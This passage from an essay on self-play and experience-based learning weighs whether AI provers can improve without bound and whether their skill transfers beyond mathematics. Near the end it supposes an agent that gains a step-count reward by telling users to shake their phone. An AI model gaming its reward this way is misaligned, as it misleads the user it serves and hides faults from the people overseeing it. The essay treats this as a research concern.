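The first premise is true, but the argument depends on the second, which is false as stated because a prover can work through endless sums without learning anything after the first few thousand. The table covers the four senses of "unbounded" separately.

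| Sense of "unbounded" | Does it follow from the endless supply of theorems? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| The supply of tasks never ends | Yes | Nothing |
| Performance on one task never stops rising | No | A task with no top score, and a method that keeps raising the score |
| Skill spreads to ever more tasks | No | Evidence that skill in one area helps in others |
| The rate of improvement rises | No | Results that make the training itself better |

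The second row is easy to misjudge because a measure of performance can go to infinity even when nothing remarkable has happened. Ord gives the example of the average time between mistakes. A prover that solves 90% of the problems on a test fails once in every 10 problems. At 99% it fails once in 100, and at 99.9% once in 1,000. At 100%, the average number of problems between failures would be infinite, but the prover would only have mastered one test.

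For the fourth row, some theorems could help improve AI. A faster practical way to multiply matrices would speed up almost all training, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1% by improving the code for that operation. But very few theorems are relevant to training AI, and nothing makes a conjecturer favour those that are.

A defender of the argument can fall back on the weaker claim that a Go program must eventually run out of room for improvement but a prover never will, so when a prover plateaus, there is always more for a better method to find. This is true, but it only removes the ceiling as an obstacle to endless improvement. Plateaus remain an obstacle, and they are what stopped the systems in the Lean experiments.

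Ord told Wiblin that there are infinitely many true statements, so someone has to pick out the interesting ones, and he was not convinced that AI could do it. He added that mathematicians also create whole new theories. Before Claude Shannon invented information theory, nobody could ask how much information a noisy telephone line can carry, so no list of open problems could have included the question. The results of autumn 2026 do not answer Ord's objection, because people chose nearly all of the problems, but they do weaken it a little. A model that can find unexpected connections between fields is doing part of what the creators of new theories do, and researchers have barely begun to test whether such models can choose good questions.

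### From mathematics to everything else

Even a prover that improved forever would be limited to mathematics unless its skill carried over to other work. Christian Szegedy, then a researcher at Google, argued in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that the skill would carry over. Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical writing into a formal language such as Lean. Szegedy reasoned that a system that could translate the whole mathematical literature would have to understand ordinary language and reason well. The translator and the prover could train each other with little human help, because a good translation gives the prover something it can prove, and a successful proof suggests that the translation was sensible. The finished system could reason about any part of mathematics or computer science.

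The step from mathematics to programming is the safest part of this argument. The claim that a sorting program always puts its list in order is a theorem, so a strong prover can check software without learning a new kind of skill. AlphaProof trained on statements that a language model had translated into Lean, which shows that large-scale translation works. But that model had learned to understand language from human text, not from translating. Outside mathematics and computing, Szegedy's conclusion depends on the premise that formal reasoning is most of what general intelligence requires.

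Researchers have tested a smaller version of that premise by training language models on mathematics and measuring their other abilities. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues examined more than 20 models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved correspondingly in other areas. They then trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematical problems alone, using two methods. Reinforcement learning also improved its performance in other subjects, while training it to imitate written solutions often made it worse at tasks outside mathematics.

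This is encouraging for self-play, which also relies on practice. *SPIRAL*, another 2025 study, is more encouraging because it used self-play in a game. A 4-billion-parameter model played Kuhn poker, a three-card form of poker, against copies of itself. It saw no mathematical problems in training, but its scores improved by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning. *Absolute Zero* also found a transfer of skill, from programming to mathematics.

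Such gains may instead come from skills the model already had. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained a mathematical model from the same family, Qwen, with random rewards. Its score on a standard mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have brought out something the model could already do. Models from other families did not benefit in the same way. Poker training may likewise have brought out reasoning habits that a Qwen model had already learned from human text. If so, the transfer is real but limited, because training can bring out existing skills only once.

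The evidence from 2026 is less direct. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did worse in Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method than we would expect if skill in mathematics carried over freely to research in general. But the models tested were older than the ones that produced the best proofs, and nobody has published results for the newest systems on a comparable problem.

### Learning from experience

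David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that agents which learn mainly from experience will become superhuman in many fields. They say that AI is using up the human data that has driven its recent progress, and that imitating people can't take it far beyond what people know. An agent that acts in the world and learns from the results has no such limit, they say, because its experience grows as it becomes more capable. They cite AlphaProof as an early example.

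In a game, the reward can be based on who wins, and Silver and Sutton think the world has enough signals to provide rewards outside games too. If a user wants to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and daily step count. If the user wants to learn Spanish, it might be an exam result. The agent would also learn from the user's reactions which signals to use, so people could correct a badly chosen reward.

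Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on this idea. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $5 billion in April 2026, when it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round. The company aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. Its staff include three of Silver's colleagues from AlphaStar, among them Wojciech Czarnecki, who led the study that compared games to spinning tops, and Junhyuk Oh, who led the work on the machine-discovered learning rule. *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (Adshead, 2026) describes the company as "anti-LLM", meaning that it rejects large language models as the route to advanced AI, and reports that it calls its planned systems "superlearners". The funding shows that investors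 find the argument plausible, but it is not evidence that the argument is right. AlphaStar gives some reason for doubt, because it reached only a very low level in a short test without human games.

The argument assumes that signals from the world can provide feedback as reliable as the rules of Go. Critics doubt this for any field without a reliable way to check results. Ord notes that much of AI's recent progress came from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and that performance may level off elsewhere, even with unlimited computing power. For example, an agent rewarded for its user's step count could raise the count by advising the user to shake the phone. The user would probably notice and correct this, but nobody can easily spot a similar fault in an agent that advises on a merger or a prison sentence, where the right answer may stay in dispute for years. Such faults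 violate Schaul's feedback condition, which requires the reward to stay in line with what people actually want.

The second problem is delay. Silver and Sutton could fairly reply that people also learn medicine, business and politics without a verifier, but human experts take decades to do so. AlphaGo Zero finished a million games every 33 hours in its 40-day run, whereas a language-teaching agent with a million pupils would have to wait months for a million exam results. Ord makes the same point about a hypothetical superintelligence trained entirely in a data centre. He compares it to a brilliant new graduate, who could get an entry-level job anywhere but would not be ready to run Apple, because that takes experience of the company's culture, of business cycles and of new conditions as they arise. He guesses that the extra learning could take between six months and 20 years, depending on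 the job. Many copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for new events to happen.

Sutton's more recent work puts him closer to the critics on this point. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company he founded with his former student Khurram Javed. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating its approximate picture of the world for as long as it operates. They also call training on synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent in the real world will never run out of things to learn, just as a prover will never run out of theorems. But the agent will have to wait for real-world results to learn many of these things, and self-play is fast because it avoids that wait.
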